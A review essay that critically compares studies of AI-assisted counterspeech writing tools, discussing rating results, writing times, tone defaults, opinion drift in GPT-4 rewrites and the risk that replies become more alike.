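Half an hour is a long time to spend on one reply. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, present a quicker tool that runs inside the browser:

1. The user pastes in the hateful comment and has to add an idea or some wording of their own.
2. The user says whether they are the target, another member of the targeted group or an ally, and chooses a length and a formal or familiar style.
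3. The software finds the five most similar comments in a dataset of 5,003 hateful comments with replies, and gives these examples to an LLM, Llama 3.3.
4. The LLM writes three drafts. The user picks one, edits it and decides whether to post it.

The researchers recruited ten adults aged 23 to 32 through their own networks to try the tool. Each participant chose three hateful comments from a set of eight and answered them first without the tool, then with it. About a week later, participants rated each other's replies from 1 to 5, and each reply received four ratings.

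| | Unaided | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.11 | 3.98 |
| Absence of toxicity | 3.87 | 4.20 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.28 |
| Specificity | 3.69 | 3.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.60 |
| Writing time | 2.52 minutes | 3.88 minutes |

The higher ratings are weak evidence that the tool improved the replies. Everyone used it second, on comments they had already thought about, so practice could explain some of the gain. The raters agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha between −0.02 and 0.31). They had also used the tool themselves and may have recognized its phrasing.

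The increase in time is harder to dismiss, since people should be faster when they answer a comment for the second time. At these rates, an hour of writing would produce about 15 replies instead of 24. Participants may have spent some of the extra time learning the tool, and the delay would matter less to an activist who spends two hours looking for posts. The extra time would also be worthwhile if the tool got more people to reply, but willingness to post rose for only four of the ten participants, fell for two and stayed the same for the rest.

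Participants felt responsible for their replies because they had supplied the idea and chosen the draft. They were less happy with how the drafts sounded. Schmidt and Koch had instructed the model to be empathetic, and to prioritize this over the user's input if the two conflicted. People who asked for sarcasm or blunt criticism therefore often got something gentle. One objected to the phrase "I understand where you're coming from" because they did not understand the other person. Some participants from targeted groups found sympathy for the person posting hate speech invalidating. Others welcomed the restraint, including one who feared that their usual replies reflected badly on their group.

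The field experiments on empathy mostly asked people who had posted hate speech to think about the people under attack. A reply such as "I understand where you're coming from" instead offers understanding to the person who posted it. Evidence that appeals on a target's behalf sometimes work is therefore no reason to make targets sympathize with their attackers.

A reply can also be angry without being abusive, as in "That's a cruel thing to say, and it's false". An angry reply might do less to change the author's behavior than an appeal to empathy, but it could mean more to the target. The person whose name is on the reply should choose between them. Schmidt and Koch suggest letting users choose a strategy, such as factual correction, disapproval or solidarity. This would be a better safeguard than a fixed tone, as long as the tool still blocks abuse.

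### Human, AI and joint comments

A larger experiment, reported in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025), compared comments by people, by AI and by both together. The researchers showed 103 people in India and the United States two Reddit threads, one with homophobic comments and one with Islamophobic comments. Everyone had to write a "constructive" comment of at least 50 words on each thread. About half wrote alone. The others first drafted at least 20 words, then had GPT-4 rewrite the draft to be, for example, more polite or more logical. They could accept, edit or reject the result. GPT-4 also wrote comments on its own.

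Another 157 people then compared pairs of comments that took the same side, and chose the more constructive one:

| Comparison | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human or joint | 401 | Joint comment preferred in 64% |
| Human or AI | 141 | AI comment preferred in 74% |
| Joint or AI | 185 | AI comment preferred in 55%, not a significant difference |

Shahid and colleagues report that raters chose AI comments 8.51 times as often as human ones, but their calculation counts each pair twice. Raters chose the AI comment in 74% of pairs, which is a little under three times as often as the human one. Either way, raters did not find the comments more constructive when humans were involved. If constructiveness were the only aim, the platform might as well let the model write alone.

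But a constructive comment isn't necessarily counterspeech. Participants wrote from their own point of view, and 45% of the Indian writers held negative views of Islam. A platform that offers such a tool to everyone will therefore help both sides of an argument, and could help people express hostility more politely. One participant called Muslims "hardcore" compared with followers of other religions, and GPT-4 changed this to "deep-seated religious commitment". The participant rejected the change because it made the point sound positive.

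The researchers also found 12 cases (12.7%) in which GPT-4's version changed the opinion the writer was expressing, usually when that opinion was mixed. One Indian participant wanted to protect the rights of LGBTQ people but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote in favor of it. The change was less visible when a Muslim participant, who had the most direct experience of the hatred, gave up part of what they had to say in a reply to Islamophobia. They accepted a "neutral" rewrite because they suspected that their own views were too biased.

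In the survey afterward, 76% of those who used GPT-4 felt the comment was theirs, compared with 79% of those who wrote alone. The difference was not significant, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points. People with AI help finished in 5.2 minutes, compared with 6.7 for those without it. This seems to contradict Schmidt and Koch, but the tasks differed. Here the model could take over the work of turning a rough draft into 50 polished words, while in Schmidt and Koch people who would otherwise have written a quick reply had to compare three drafts.

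These three studies measured what people thought of a text, and none tested replies in a real conversation. A better test would randomly assign people who have just come across hate speech to be offered a tool, an ordinary chatbot or nothing. Researchers could then count how many people reply and see how targets and onlookers react. The test would also include people who would otherwise have said nothing, who are supposed to benefit most.

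### Do shared drafts make replies more alike?

If many people use the same tool, their replies may start to sound the same. That would undermine the case for human authors, which depends partly on different people bringing different experiences to their replies.

Shahid and colleagues tested whether writing with AI makes people's comments more alike by comparing comments that different people had written on the same thread from the same side. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity in wording averaged 0.33 for comments people wrote alone and 0.30 for comments written with AI. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.41 and 0.42, respectively. Neither difference was significant, and the comments written with AI used a slightly wider vocabulary.

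This is encouraging, but some of the variety probably survived because participants had to write a draft before using GPT-4. Shahid and colleagues cite research in which autocomplete suggestions made people's writing more alike. Those suggestions appear while people are still deciding what to say, so whether people write a draft before getting AI help may matter more than how much AI text is in the final comment.

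Similarity scores can also miss a change in approach. Suppose ten people answering a post on their own would variously express anger, correct a false claim, make a joke or appeal to empathy. If they all used a tool that favors empathy, they might write ten empathetic replies with little wording in common. In this experiment, GPT-4 made comments more positive and less toxic on average, but Shahid and colleagues did not check whether people also became more alike in how they argued.

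The designs of the two counterspeech tools could make people's replies more alike. CounterQuill has a ready-made button for an empathetic tone but none for an angry or funny one. Schmidt and Koch's software selects its five examples based only on the hateful comment, so the model receives the same examples for any two people who answer the same comment. Their own ideas may make their drafts differ, but the fixed instruction to be empathetic makes the drafts more similar. Whoever writes that instruction has a small influence on every reply, much like the author of a moderation policy. The objection that automation imposes one view could therefore apply to counterspeech even when a person approves and posts every reply.

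Developers could check for this by having people classify replies written with and without the tool, then comparing the mix of strategies in each group. They could also vary the examples between users, or show three drafts that each take a different approach.

### Where AI should help

The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation published the report by Obermaier and colleagues in May 2026, after a workshop of researchers and practitioners. Obermaier and colleagues think AI can help people notice hate speech, decide whether to respond, write the reply and deal with the reactions. Help at all four points would address more of the reasons people gave for staying silent than a writing tool alone. For example, software could show users cases in which a reply comforted a target, or hide abusive answers from the person who replied.

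Obermaier and colleagues propose dividing the work of writing replies between AI and people. AI could help with logical arguments, de-escalation and pointing out contradictions, while people provide empathy and solidarity and stand up for shared norms. The group calls for a "machine in the loop", meaning that AI supports a person's judgment without replacing it. The proposal is expert opinion, and it isn't independent of the research above, because the group included two of the researchers behind the survey of counterspeakers and one behind CounterQuill.

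Still, it fits what users asked for. The survey respondents wanted facts, and some of Schmidt and Koch's participants missed support for factual arguments. The two tools focus instead on empathy, which Obermaier and colleagues would leave largely to people. In support of this focus, Ding and colleagues cite the Twitter experiment led by Hangartner, in which appeals to empathy made people more likely to delete hateful posts. CounterQuill leaves part of the empathy to its users by having them think about how the target might feel before it rewrites anything. One participant imagined answering an attack on gay people by mentioning a gay son with dreams and hopes of his own. A model can improve the wording of that reply, but the reply is truthful only if the person posting it has a gay son.

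Obermaier and colleagues also warn about side effects. People may accept a suggestion without thinking, so the researchers advise users to read a reply aloud or imagine sending it to a relative before posting. Many tools will mostly reach people who are already willing to speak up. Prompts that urge users to intervene also shift responsibility from the platform that hosts the hate speech to its users, which matters if platforms cut moderation at the same time.

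They leave open how much AI help a reply can contain before it needs a label. Counting the words AI wrote would be a poor test, because a reply can still be honest after AI has corrected it throughout, but a single invented sentence about a gay friend misleads readers.
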